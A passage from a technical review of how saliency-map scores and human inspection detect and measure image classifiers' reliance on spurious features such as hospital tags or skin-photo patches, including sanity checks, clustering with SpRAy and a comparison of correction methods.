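That information may have little to do with highlighting the wrong feature. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that did not contain the planted feature and did not belong to its class. A person would see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for these images. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a network processes unrelated classes. The classifier may instead recognise some other side effect of the altered training data. Comparing two groups of clean networks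 with different training data would help distinguish these explanations.

Applying the method to a single suspect network also takes a lot of work, because it requires many networks whose reliance is already known. The classifier then learns to detect the particular feature planted in those networks. A high Explainer Divergence Score doesn't validate WR, because the classifier can use differences anywhere in the map, while WR covers only the mask.

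### Different amounts of a wrong feature in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and varied how strongly an artefact correlated with the condition. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. Each test set had the same proportion of artefacts as the training set, so a network's reliance on the artefact could not be detected from its accuracy.

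Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the artefact's pixels that are among the top 10% of pixels in the map. This is WR with the threshold set separately for each map so that exactly 10% of its pixels are active. The chance level is therefore always 0.10, which makes diffuse and concentrated maps much easier to compare. The drawback is that large features can't reach the maximum score. If an artefact covers 20% of the image, at most half of its pixels can be in the top 10%.

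They also compared the maps for the same image with and without the artefact, using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern. If adding the artefact changes the prediction, the map should change too, and the correlation should be low.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best on the two measures. Attri-Net is a classifier with built-in explanations. It generates a map for each disease, showing how the image would have to change to look like one from the opposite class, and bases its prediction on these maps. Using it means replacing the existing network, whereas SHAP can explain a network that is already trained. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the thin lines. It assigns values to whole regions of the image, and a small, compact tag is more likely than a thin line to fit inside one. Confounder sensitivity for Guided Backpropagation was similar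 whether or not the training data contained artefacts.

The networks trained without artefacts are a weaker control than they appear. Sun and colleagues expected a perfect explanation to have a sensitivity of 0 when no training image had contained artefacts. But they scored only images for which adding or removing the artefact changed the predicted class. An accurate map should highlight the artefact to some extent in those images, even if the network never learned to associate it with the disease. Scoring images whose predictions stay the same would be a cleaner test for false alarms.

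The selection also left no images in some of the tests with 100% contamination, where one would expect reliance to be strongest. So the experiment supports the recommendation to use SHAP for small, compact artefacts, but provides less evidence about how often SHAP raises false alarms.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A possible reason for the results with Guided Backpropagation was already known. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps each time. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed nearly the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies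 Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

In a separate test, the team trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but learned nothing about how images relate to classes. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

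Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Randomising the top layers scrambled the sign of each pixel's attribution, but the absolute values still outlined the object clearly enough for a viewer to recognise a bird. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image itself appears in the explanation, as the square does in DecoyMNIST. WR keeps only positive values, so it retains some of the sign information that a map of absolute values would lose.

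*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on Guided Backpropagation, finding that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that one, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that the same method highlighted the hospital tags in networks that did not use them. Both results can be right if the method's behaviour varies with the task and the appearance of the feature. A general ranking of methods would then be of limited use.

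Passing the randomisation test is a minimal requirement and does not rule out false alarms. Input gradients passed it in 2018 but still produced false alarms in the 2022 experiments. A map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight a feature that the trained network ignores.

### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Some failures follow from properties that researchers have regarded as strengths. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline:

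$$
\sum_j \Phi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).
$$

Here Φ is the attribution of feature *j* and μ is the baseline, which can be a single black image or a whole dataset. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

With a single baseline image, these properties determine the attribution for such a model. If *g* is the function for a wrong feature of strength *c*, the feature's attribution at *c* = 2 with a baseline of 0 must be *g*(2) − *g*(0), regardless of the values of *g* elsewhere. The table gives four examples.

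| Function *g*(*c*) | Attribution at *c* = 2 | Output when *c* falls to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, *c*) | 1 | Unchanged |
| *c*/2 | 1 | Falls by 0.05 |
| min(2*c*, 3 − *c*) | 1 | Rises by 0.1 |
| 1 − \|*c* − 1\| | 0 | Rises by 0.1 |

The first three have the same attribution, but their outputs respond differently when the feature is slightly weaker. The fourth has an attribution of 0, although its output is sensitive to the feature. Removing the feature entirely would not reveal this sensitivity either, because the output is 0 at both *c* = 2 and *c* = 0. Halving the feature's strength would reveal it, because the output is 1 at *c* = 1.

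Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to decide whether small changes to a feature's current value would affect the model's output. Guessing gives a sensitivity and a specificity that add up to 1. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better result if the model can be any member of a sufficiently rich class, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

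The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it does not mean that SHAP maps of trained networks are random, and it is compatible with the good results for SHAP on chest X-rays. It also does not apply to linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average, too, in experiments with eight standard datasets, including images. They criticise a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values (which SHAP estimates) close to zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect. Interpreting a WR of 0 as evidence that a network ignores a patch is the same mistake.

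Which method is more suitable depends on the change being studied. Input gradients correctly describe very small changes. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly describes complete removal in the four examples, because the features do not interact. In a real network, features do interact. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the change of interest and running the model repeatedly on inputs with that change, as the tests in the previous section do for a wrong feature.

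### Trivial maps that score well

Choosing an explanation method by its score on a general quality metric is also risky. Domeniconi and colleagues tested such metrics on deliberately meaningless maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one map, every pixel had the value 0.5 except for one 0 and one 1. Average Drop, a widely used metric, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the class probability falls. The meaningless map scored comparably to real methods on Average Drop and on ADCC, a composite metric that includes it.

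The same map shows how sensitive WR can be to α. The map's mean is exactly 0.5, so if α is set to that mean, only the brightest pixel is active and WR is close to 0 for any mask of reasonable size. If other maps in the test set lower α to 0.4, every pixel but one is active and WR is 1 or nearly 1. In both cases, the mass share stays close to the share of the image that the mask covers, which correctly indicates that the map does not single out the feature.

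ROAD (Remove and Debias) gave the meaningless maps low scores. It removes pixels in two orders, highest attribution first and lowest first, and averages the difference in class probability between the two. It replaces the removed pixels with values blended from the surrounding ones to avoid sharp edges. ROAD uses only the ranking of the pixels, so Domeniconi and colleagues combined it with measures of a map's size and stability in a new metric, ARCC. On their images of geometric shapes, ARCC correlated best with the similarity between a map and the outline of the shape, and Average Drop correlated worst. On FunnyBirds, another synthetic dataset, ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

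The outline is a good standard only if the networks use nothing but the shape, and the suppressor argument casts some doubt on whether they do. To find a small shape in a crowded picture, a network has to compare the shape's pixels with those around them, so changing the background could change the output even though the background does not predict the class. This probably affects mostly pixels near the shape, but it means that even a synthetic dataset lacks a perfect ground truth.

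### Testing the score on two known networks

Failures depend on the method, the feature and the network, so the practical solution is to test the score before using it. The test requires training two networks with the same architecture as the suspect one. The first is trained on data in which the wrong feature appears only in images of one class, and the second on data in which the feature is added at random to images of every class. If the score cannot distinguish these two networks, it cannot be used to tell whether the suspect network relies on the feature.

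For skin lesions, this means training the second network on photographs with patches pasted into benign and malignant cases equally often. Training it on photographs without patches would be simpler, but the patches in the test images would then be unfamiliar, which might affect both the output and the maps. Training on random patches gives the network a chance to learn that they are uninformative. The pasted patches should also look like the real ones, or the network may learn to ignore only the pasted kind.

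Adding the feature to new images confirms whether the training worked, and Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs for the spurious score are convenient for this check. One then computes WR for both networks with identical settings. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the class that the feature accompanies, since its influence should appear there. This class may differ from the predicted one, so the choice should be the same for all the networks, including the suspect one.

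Suppose WR is 0.72 for the network that relies on the wrong feature and 0.18 for the one that does not. A suspect network with a score of 0.65 probably relies on the feature. If the two scores are instead 0.72 and 0.61, a score of 0.65 indicates very little. Training several networks of each kind shows how much the score varies by chance. If networks that rely on the feature range from 0.55 to 0.80 and the others from 0.50 to 0.70, the score cannot reliably classify a single network, even if the averages clearly differ.

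The measurements for hospital tags show why the explanation method needs testing on each task. On hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients scores separated the networks that relied on the tag from those that did not. On dog breeds, the scores hardly separated them, even though the networks that relied on the tag scored higher than on hand X-rays.

Real networks often rely on a wrong feature only partly. A series of networks like that of Sun and colleagues, trained with the feature in 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% of the images of one class, would show whether the score rises steadily with reliance or jumps at some point. The score should be plotted against measured reliance, because two networks trained on the same proportion can rely on the feature to different degrees.

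If training more networks takes too much compute, a minimal version of the test replaces the suspect network's weights with random ones and recomputes WR. If the score hardly changes, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. A large change is less informative, as the results for input gradients show. Neither version covers features that look different from the one tested, so a method that passes with a hospital tag may still miss a blurred background.

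## Inspecting the maps and combining them with the score

A score measures only the feature in the mask, even if it separates known networks. To find other wrong features, someone has to look at the maps. Friedrich and colleagues computed WR and also viewed 200 random maps for each combination of correction method and explanation method. With six correction methods and three explanation methods, that makes 3,600 maps, which would take five hours to view at five seconds each.

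### Dark corners in the skin photographs

On ISIC 2019, inspecting the maps revealed a wrong feature that nobody had masked. Friedrich and colleagues had trained one network with a penalty for explanations that highlighted the coloured patches. Its Grad-CAM map for a photograph with a red patch highlighted the photograph's dark corners. They concluded that the dataset might contain further confounders and ran their remaining experiments only on the two decoy datasets.

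WR could not have revealed this problem. A network that switched from patches to corners could even get a lower score, which would look like an improvement.

Grad-CAM is coarse and can highlight regions the network does not use, so the map does not prove that the network relies on the corners. A direct test would be to lighten the corners and count how many answers change, though there would be little reason to try this without first seeing the map.

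### What the score adds

A person can view a few hundred maps, whereas a program can score every image that contains the wrong feature. An inspector can then sort the images by score and view the unusual ones first. An average WR of 0.4 may mean that 40 images in 100 score 1 and the rest score 0, or that all of them score 0.4. The first pattern suggests that the explanations differ between two groups of images, and comparing the groups may show why.

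Repeating the training also shows how much the score varies by chance, which an inspector can't measure by comparing two sets of maps by eye. For the uncorrected DecoyMNIST network, Grad-CAM maps had an average WR of 38.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points over five training runs. If a single retrained network scored 3 points lower, the difference could easily be due to chance.

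Yet the Grad-CAM map that Friedrich and colleagues show for this uncorrected network does not highlight the square. They regard the score as clear evidence of a shortcut and the mismatch as a reason to doubt the explanation methods. A simpler cause may be that the published map comes from an image in which the square is inactive. The square is only slightly larger than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, so many images probably score close to 0 or close to 1. With an average of 38.7%, the square could be inactive in more than half of them.

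The colours may also make an active square hard to see. They run from white at 0 to yellow at 1, so a pixel just above the mean counts fully towards WR but looks almost white. Printing each map's own score beside it would show whether the image is an exception or the colours are misleading. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a similar score with each map in an experiment where a patch associated with dogs leads a network to mistake ships for dogs. The score is the percentage of the map's top 10% of saliency that lies inside the patch.

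### What people notice in explanations

The best-known evidence that inspection works comes from a classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained badly in *Why Should I Trust You?* They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

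Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations for the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Three evaluators independently judged the students' written answers, and the majority decided.

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment cannot show by how much. The students answered the same questions twice, and no control group looked at the pictures again without explanations. The study also didn't include a reliable classifier, so LIME might have made the students more suspicious of any model.

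A later experiment addressed the first problem with a control map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a husky-and-wolf task in which some participants saw a map computed from the image without using the classifier. All the real explanation methods gave better results than this map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, describes what is probably the same study, with 1,150 participants recruited online. They saw a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. Participants who saw the uninformative maps did worse than those who saw no maps.

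Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on a planted feature and others were normal. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible wrong features. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

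| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Relying model, no warning | Relying model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the relying model only if they had both the warning and TCAV. An explanation made unwarned participants more hesitant about this model; their median rating was 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants shown influential training images gave the normal model the same rating. With SmoothGrad, the warning did not change the median for either model.

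TCAV may have had an advantage because it scores named concepts, so participants do not have to spot the planted feature in a picture if it is one of those concepts. Even so, warned participants who saw TCAV scores gave the normal model a median of only 3, the same as those who saw only predictions. The gap between the two models was therefore one point, no larger than with SmoothGrad.

Participants in the wolf study and this one also answered different questions. Naming the feature in an explanation is easier than deciding whether a model is fit for use, and a person might notice a tag without considering it a serious fault. Someone who wants to find wrong features should therefore ask inspectors what each map highlights and judge the model later.

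Ratings of trust can even be misleading. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that participants tended to be more confident in the model's wrong outputs the more explanation they received. These explanations used attributes and example images instead of saliency maps, but a map that clearly highlights the wrong feature could plausibly have the same effect.

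### Does the order of the maps matter?

An inspector may distrust later explanations after seeing several bad ones early, or become careless after a run of good ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly marked what a fictitious face classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

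In the first experiment, every participant saw 40 boxes, 60% of them correct. The wrong boxes came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for the third. In all three groups, participants' final boxes covered about 76% of the face on average. When the model's box was wrong, its overlap with the participant's box averaged 0.18. Perfect corrections would have given about 0.13, because half of the wrong boxes already overlapped the face by a quarter. Participants therefore seldom accepted a wrong box.

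Pesenti and colleagues found one small order effect. On difficult images with wrong boxes, agreement was 0.19 among people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 among those who saw them late. In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session did not significantly affect their agreement with it in the second.

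Image difficulty mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, the participants' boxes covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. Shuffling the maps takes no effort and is still worth doing, but an inspector gains more from enlarging small maps and looking twice at unclear ones. The participants also knew that a good explanation covers the face. Someone looking for an unknown wrong feature has no such template, so the results apply more to correcting explanations than to discovering what is wrong with them.

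### How many maps to inspect

If a pattern appears in a fraction *p* of the maps, the probability that *n* random maps contain no example of it is

$$
P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n .
$$

A pattern in 2% of the maps is missing from a sample of 50 with probability 0.36, and from a sample of 200 with probability 0.02.

| Share of maps with the pattern | 50 maps | 200 maps | 500 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
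| 2% | 0.36 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

These figures assume that the inspector notices the pattern whenever it appears. If the inspector notices only half of the examples, a 2% pattern behaves like a 1% pattern, and the probability of missing it in 200 maps rises to 0.13. A single example may also look like an accident, and the probability that 200 maps contain fewer than three examples of a 2% pattern is about 0.24.

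An inspector who finds no instance of a pattern in *n* random maps can use the same formula to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the pattern appears in no more than about 3/*n* of all maps. This limit is 1.5% for 200 maps and about 6% for 50.

Sampling each class separately is more efficient if the pattern belongs to one class. Suppose a tag appears in 20% of the images of one class, which makes up a tenth of the test set. The tag then appears in only 2% of all images, but a sample of 20 maps from that class has just a 1% chance of missing it. Sampling correct and incorrect predictions separately is useful for the same reason. In the wolf study, the students probably learned more from the two mistakes than from the eight correct answers.

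The images also have to contain the feature. If it is rare in the test set but common where the model will be used, no sample of the test maps will help much.

Random samples are necessary for estimating how common a pattern is, but a selected sample can be better for discovering it. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online participants to choose between two text classifiers after reading explanations for a few documents. One classifier scored 94.0% on its original test set but 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained after the team had removed many unreliable words, scored 88.6% on the original test set and 69.0% on the new pages. Participants picked the second classifier more often when an algorithm selected documents whose explanations together covered the important words than when the documents were random. An inspector could use both kinds of sample, estimating proportions only from the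 random one.

### Fixed colours and unlabelled maps from a clean network

Plotting software often stretches the colours of each map so that its highest value is bright, which makes a nearly blank map look as strong as any other. A fixed colour scale, chosen before anyone looks at the maps, avoids this. One reasonable choice is to set the brightest colour at the 99th percentile of all values in a network's maps, so that a few extreme pixels do not darken everything else. The inspector should also see the original image beside the map, because they cannot tell what a bright spot shows without it.

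An inspector who is looking for patches will tend to see them. Mixing in unlabeled maps from a clean network shows how often this happens. The previous section described a suitable network, trained on images in which the feature appears equally often in every class. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to compare three training methods. Its 65 participants, all graduate students with computer vision experience, each rated 60 image-map pairs in random order, without knowing which model had produced which map. But they rated whether the explanation was sufficient and whether they trusted the classification, and a map that clearly highlights a wrong feature could score well on the first question.

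Here, the inspector would write down what each map highlights. Suppose the mixture contains 200 maps from the suspect network and 200 from the clean one, all for photographs with patches. If the inspector reports a highlighted patch in 120 of the suspect network's maps and 30 of the clean network's, the rates are 60% and 15%, a difference of 45 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8 points. If the counts are instead 120 and 110, the difference is 5 points with a margin of about 10, and the inspector has probably learned only that the explanation method tends to highlight patches.

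The inspector must not be able to tell the two networks' maps apart by their overall strength. If one network has much larger gradients, a shared colour scale would make its maps brighter. Scaling each network's maps by that network's 99th percentile hides this difference but preserves the differences between images within each network. A second inspector should look at the same maps independently, because a pattern that only one person sees is a weak basis for drawing thousands of masks.

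Telling inspectors beforehand which feature is suspected invites false reports, but people who know nothing about shortcuts may overlook obvious ones. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a compromise in a study where participants mark concepts that a classifier should not use. The instructions explain shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow but let participants judge the concepts themselves.

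### Grouping the maps with SpRAy

Viewing maps one by one is slow, and a faint pattern that recurs in hundreds of maps may not stand out in any of them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every map.

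One first computes a map for every image of interest with layer-wise relevance propagation and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. The next step is to measure how similar each pair of maps is. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity between maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ:

$$
s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).
$$

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they become more different. The setting σ controls how quickly it falls. To save computation, one can keep only the similarities between each map and its nearest neighbours and set the others to 0.

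The similarities form a matrix *S*. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix with the row sums of *S*. The groups can be read from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

$$
L=I-D^{-1}S .
$$

For example, suppose that two of four maps highlight a horse and the other two highlight a tag. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and maps of different kinds have a similarity of 0.05. Each row of *S* then adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 2, and the eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.1 separates them because it has one sign for the horse maps and the opposite sign for the tag maps. If all four maps had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97, and the gap after the first would indicate a single group.

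With real data, the first several eigenvectors give each map a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the maps by these coordinates. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides what they have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector classifier that relied on a copyright tag in horse pictures. SpRAy sorted the maps into four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, the hurdles and other surroundings, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag. To confirm that the classifier relied on it, the team cut the tag out of horse pictures, which weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

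Their second finding is better evidence for grouping, because they had missed it when they inspected a neural network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy showed large gaps between the eigenvalues for the aeroplane class. One group of maps highlighted the borders of the pictures, where the team had added padding to make them square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. When the team changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

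*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to datasets with many classes. It ranks the classes by the gaps between their eigenvalues, so an inspector can start with the classes whose maps form the clearest groups. It also projects the maps' coordinates onto a two-dimensional plot, where a small separate cluster is easy to see.

SpRAy has difficulty with features whose position varies between images. The tag in the horse pictures formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture. The square in DecoyMNIST could form four, one for each corner, and the patches in skin photographs might not form a group at all. Delzer and Bender note that computing the relevance in a deeper layer of the network can help, because features that overlap or change position may be easier to separate there. But these maps no longer show places in the image, so the inspector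 has to look at the original pictures to work out what a group has in common.

Delzer and Bender also found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. The second problem probably arises because SpRAy links each map to its nearest neighbours. If it uses ten neighbours and only four maps show a rare pattern, each of those four is also linked to at least seven maps without the pattern. SpRAy may then merge the rare group into a larger one.

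A group of maps that highlight a tag can also be a false alarm, because the grouping uses the same explanations as WR. A simple check is to run SpRAy on a clean network's maps for the same images. If the same group appears there, it may reflect what is in the pictures rather than what the suspect network learned.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps with segment attribution tables. A segmentation method divides each image into meaningful regions, and the table lists the mean saliency of each. Because the rows correspond to kinds of region, the position of an object matters less than in SpRAy. In tests on a dataset derived from ImageNet, the tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images and hardly affected accuracy. The segmentation has to separate the wrong feature into its own region, though,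 so a ruler might get its own row but a blurred background probably would not.

### Alternating between inspection and scoring

It makes sense to alternate between inspecting the maps, which is good for suggesting wrong features, and scoring, which is good for measuring how strongly the maps highlight them. Researchers should first split the test images at random into two halves, one for inspection and one for scoring. Anyone who looks at enough maps will find some object that seems to be highlighted often just by chance, and scoring it on the same images would partly reproduce that coincidence.

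Suppose two inspectors view the main groups from SpRAy and 200 random maps of skin photographs from the first half. They write down everything the maps highlight apart from the lesion. Both report dark corners in the same six maps, or 3% of the sample, so the corners become a suspect. If there are several suspects, it is sensible to begin with the one that is most common or would do the most harm.

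The next step is to mask the suspected feature in the second half of the images. A program can mask dark corners by finding nearly black areas that touch a corner of the picture. A person should check a sample of these masks, since the program could mistakenly include a dark lesion at the edge. One then computes WR for the suspect network and for a clean one. The clean network from the patch test may also have learned to use the corners, so one has to train a new clean network on images in which dark corners are equally common in both classes.

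Suppose WR for the corners is 0.55 for the suspect network and 0.20 for the clean one. The inspectors view the 20 images with the highest scores and the 20 with the lowest. In the high-scoring images, they check whether the highlights follow the edge of the dark area or run along the border of the picture, as they might with any photograph. Low scores can come from faulty masks, but they can also point to another suspect feature. If most of the low-scoring maps highlight a ruler, the network may rely on the ruler instead of the corners when both are present.

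These 40 images were chosen to be extreme, so the share of them with a ruler does not measure how common rulers are. That requires a new random sample. The inspectors also test the corners by lightening them in some images and darkening them in others, and record how many answers change. They then repeat the process with the next suspect. They can reasonably stop when 200 new random maps contain nothing they have not already tested. By the calculation above, any remaining pattern that they could recognise probably appears in fewer than 1.5% of the maps, but one they could not recognise, such as a blurred background, could still be present in all of them.

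### When the score and the model's behaviour disagree

These steps give two results for each suspected feature: a score from the explanations and a measure of how much the output changes with the feature, such as the spurious score. In the table, a WR is high if it clearly exceeds the clean network's WR under the same settings. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5 would depend too much on the explanation method.

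| WR | Reliance when the input changes | What to conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | The model relies on the feature, and the explanations show it | Correct the model or the data, then repeat both tests |
| High | Absent | The explanation may be a false alarm, or the edits may have missed the reliance | Add the feature as well as removing it, test it together with other suspects, and check whether it helps the model to interpret the rest of the image |
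| Low | Present | The model relies on the feature, but the explanations miss it | Check the mask, threshold and explained class, try another explanation method, and do not use this score to judge a correction |
| Low | Absent | There is no sign that the model relies on this feature | Inspect new maps for other features |

The second row, a high WR with no change in the output, needs the most care. It is often a false alarm, but a second wrong feature can also hide the model's reliance on the first, as with the patches and rulers described earlier. If adding the feature to images with no other suspected feature also leaves the output unchanged, a false alarm is more likely.

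In the third row, the evidence from the edits should normally take precedence, provided that a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the image has little effect. The Grad-CAM map without a highlighted square is an example. The DecoyMNIST network's low test accuracy shows that it relied on the squares, even though this map did not highlight one.

Researchers can also compare the two results image by image. Suppose that removing the patch changes the network's answer for 150 of 500 photographs. If the average WR is 0.70 for those 150 and 0.30 for the other 350, the maps help identify the patients whose diagnosis depends on the patch. If the averages are 0.52 and 0.50, the maps do not help with this, even if the network's overall WR is much higher than the clean network's. In that case, a doctor who sees a highlighted patch on one patient's map would have no reason to treat that diagnosis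 as less reliable than the others.

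## Judging a model that has been corrected

When researchers find that a network relies on a wrong feature, they usually retrain it and compute WR again. A lower score may mean that the network has stopped using the feature. But if the retraining acted on the explanations, the network may have learned to produce cleaner maps while still using the feature. Friedrich and colleagues devised WR to compare six correction methods, and in that comparison the score and the network's accuracy often conflict.

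### The six correction methods

| Method | What it changes in training |
|---|---|
| RRR (right for the right reasons) | Penalises input gradients on the wrong feature |
| RRR-G | Penalises Grad-CAM values on the wrong feature |
| RBR (right for better reasons) | Penalises input gradients multiplied by an estimate of how strongly each training pixel influences the network's weights |
| CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization) | Separates the wrong feature's contribution to the output from everything else and penalises it |
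| HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) | Rewards Grad-CAM maps that match a mask of the right feature |
| CE (counterexamples) | Adds copies of the training images with random values in place of the wrong feature |

The first five add a term to the training objective, which becomes

$$
L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{exp}},
$$

where the first part measures wrong answers, the second measures wrong explanations and λ sets the balance. CE leaves the objective alone and changes only the data.

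Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on DecoyMNIST and DecoyFMNIST and VGG16 on ISIC 2019. They applied each correction from the start of training, with a mask for every training image, and repeated each training run five times. In a separate experiment on the two decoy datasets, they trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) before applying the correction. All the methods except CDEP and RBR still restored the network's accuracy.

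The published accuracies are probably a best case because of how λ was chosen. For the decoy datasets, Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. The squares in the test images have random shades, so choosing by test accuracy directly favors values that remove the model's reliance on them. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that developers working with real data may have no such test set. Delzer and Bender chose their settings on validation data with the same bias as the training data, and found the choice unreliable because so few images lacked the usual link between feature and label.

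The table gives test accuracy in percent. The two ISIC columns share the same malignant photographs and differ only in the benign ones.

| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC, benign with patches | ISIC, benign without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 94.2 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
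| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 92.8 | 87.7 |
| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 | 92.6 | 87.5 |

On DecoyMNIST, every method recovered most of the lost accuracy, and RRR matched the network trained on images without the squares. On DecoyFMNIST, RRR-G and CDEP regained only about 66% and 60% of the lost accuracy, so Friedrich and colleagues overstate the result when they write that all methods except HINT recovered it.

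### WR before and after correction

Each cell below lists the WR percentages for input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, in that order. Bold marks a score higher than the uncorrected network's.

| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 / 38.7 / 59.8 | 25.0 / 34.8 / 57.6 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 / 13.3 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 24.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
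| RRR-G | 11.9 / 1.5 / 33.3 | 2.1 / 4.6 / 38.1 | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
| RBR | 2.0 / 15.2 / 37.7 | 6.0 / 16.0 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.0 / 27.8 / 37.9 | 15.9 / **39.1** / 40.2 | 25.5 / 5.4 / **67.4** |
| HINT | 11.9 / **46.8** / 53.8 | **29.4** / 27.8 / 51.4 | 31.1 / 22.0 / 60.9 |
| CE | 7.3 / 14.7 / 36.9 | 8.1 / 24.4 / 31.1 | 32.7 / **36.6** / 61.5 |

Correction lowers WR in 49 of the 54 comparisons in the original table, although the caption says it does so for all methods on all datasets. Some of the five increases are small, but HINT's Grad-CAM score on DecoyMNIST rose by 8.1 points. The decrease in RBR's Grad-CAM score on ISIC is also doubtful. The score of 28.5 has a standard deviation of 22.7 points, so some of the five runs may well have scored higher than the uncorrected network.

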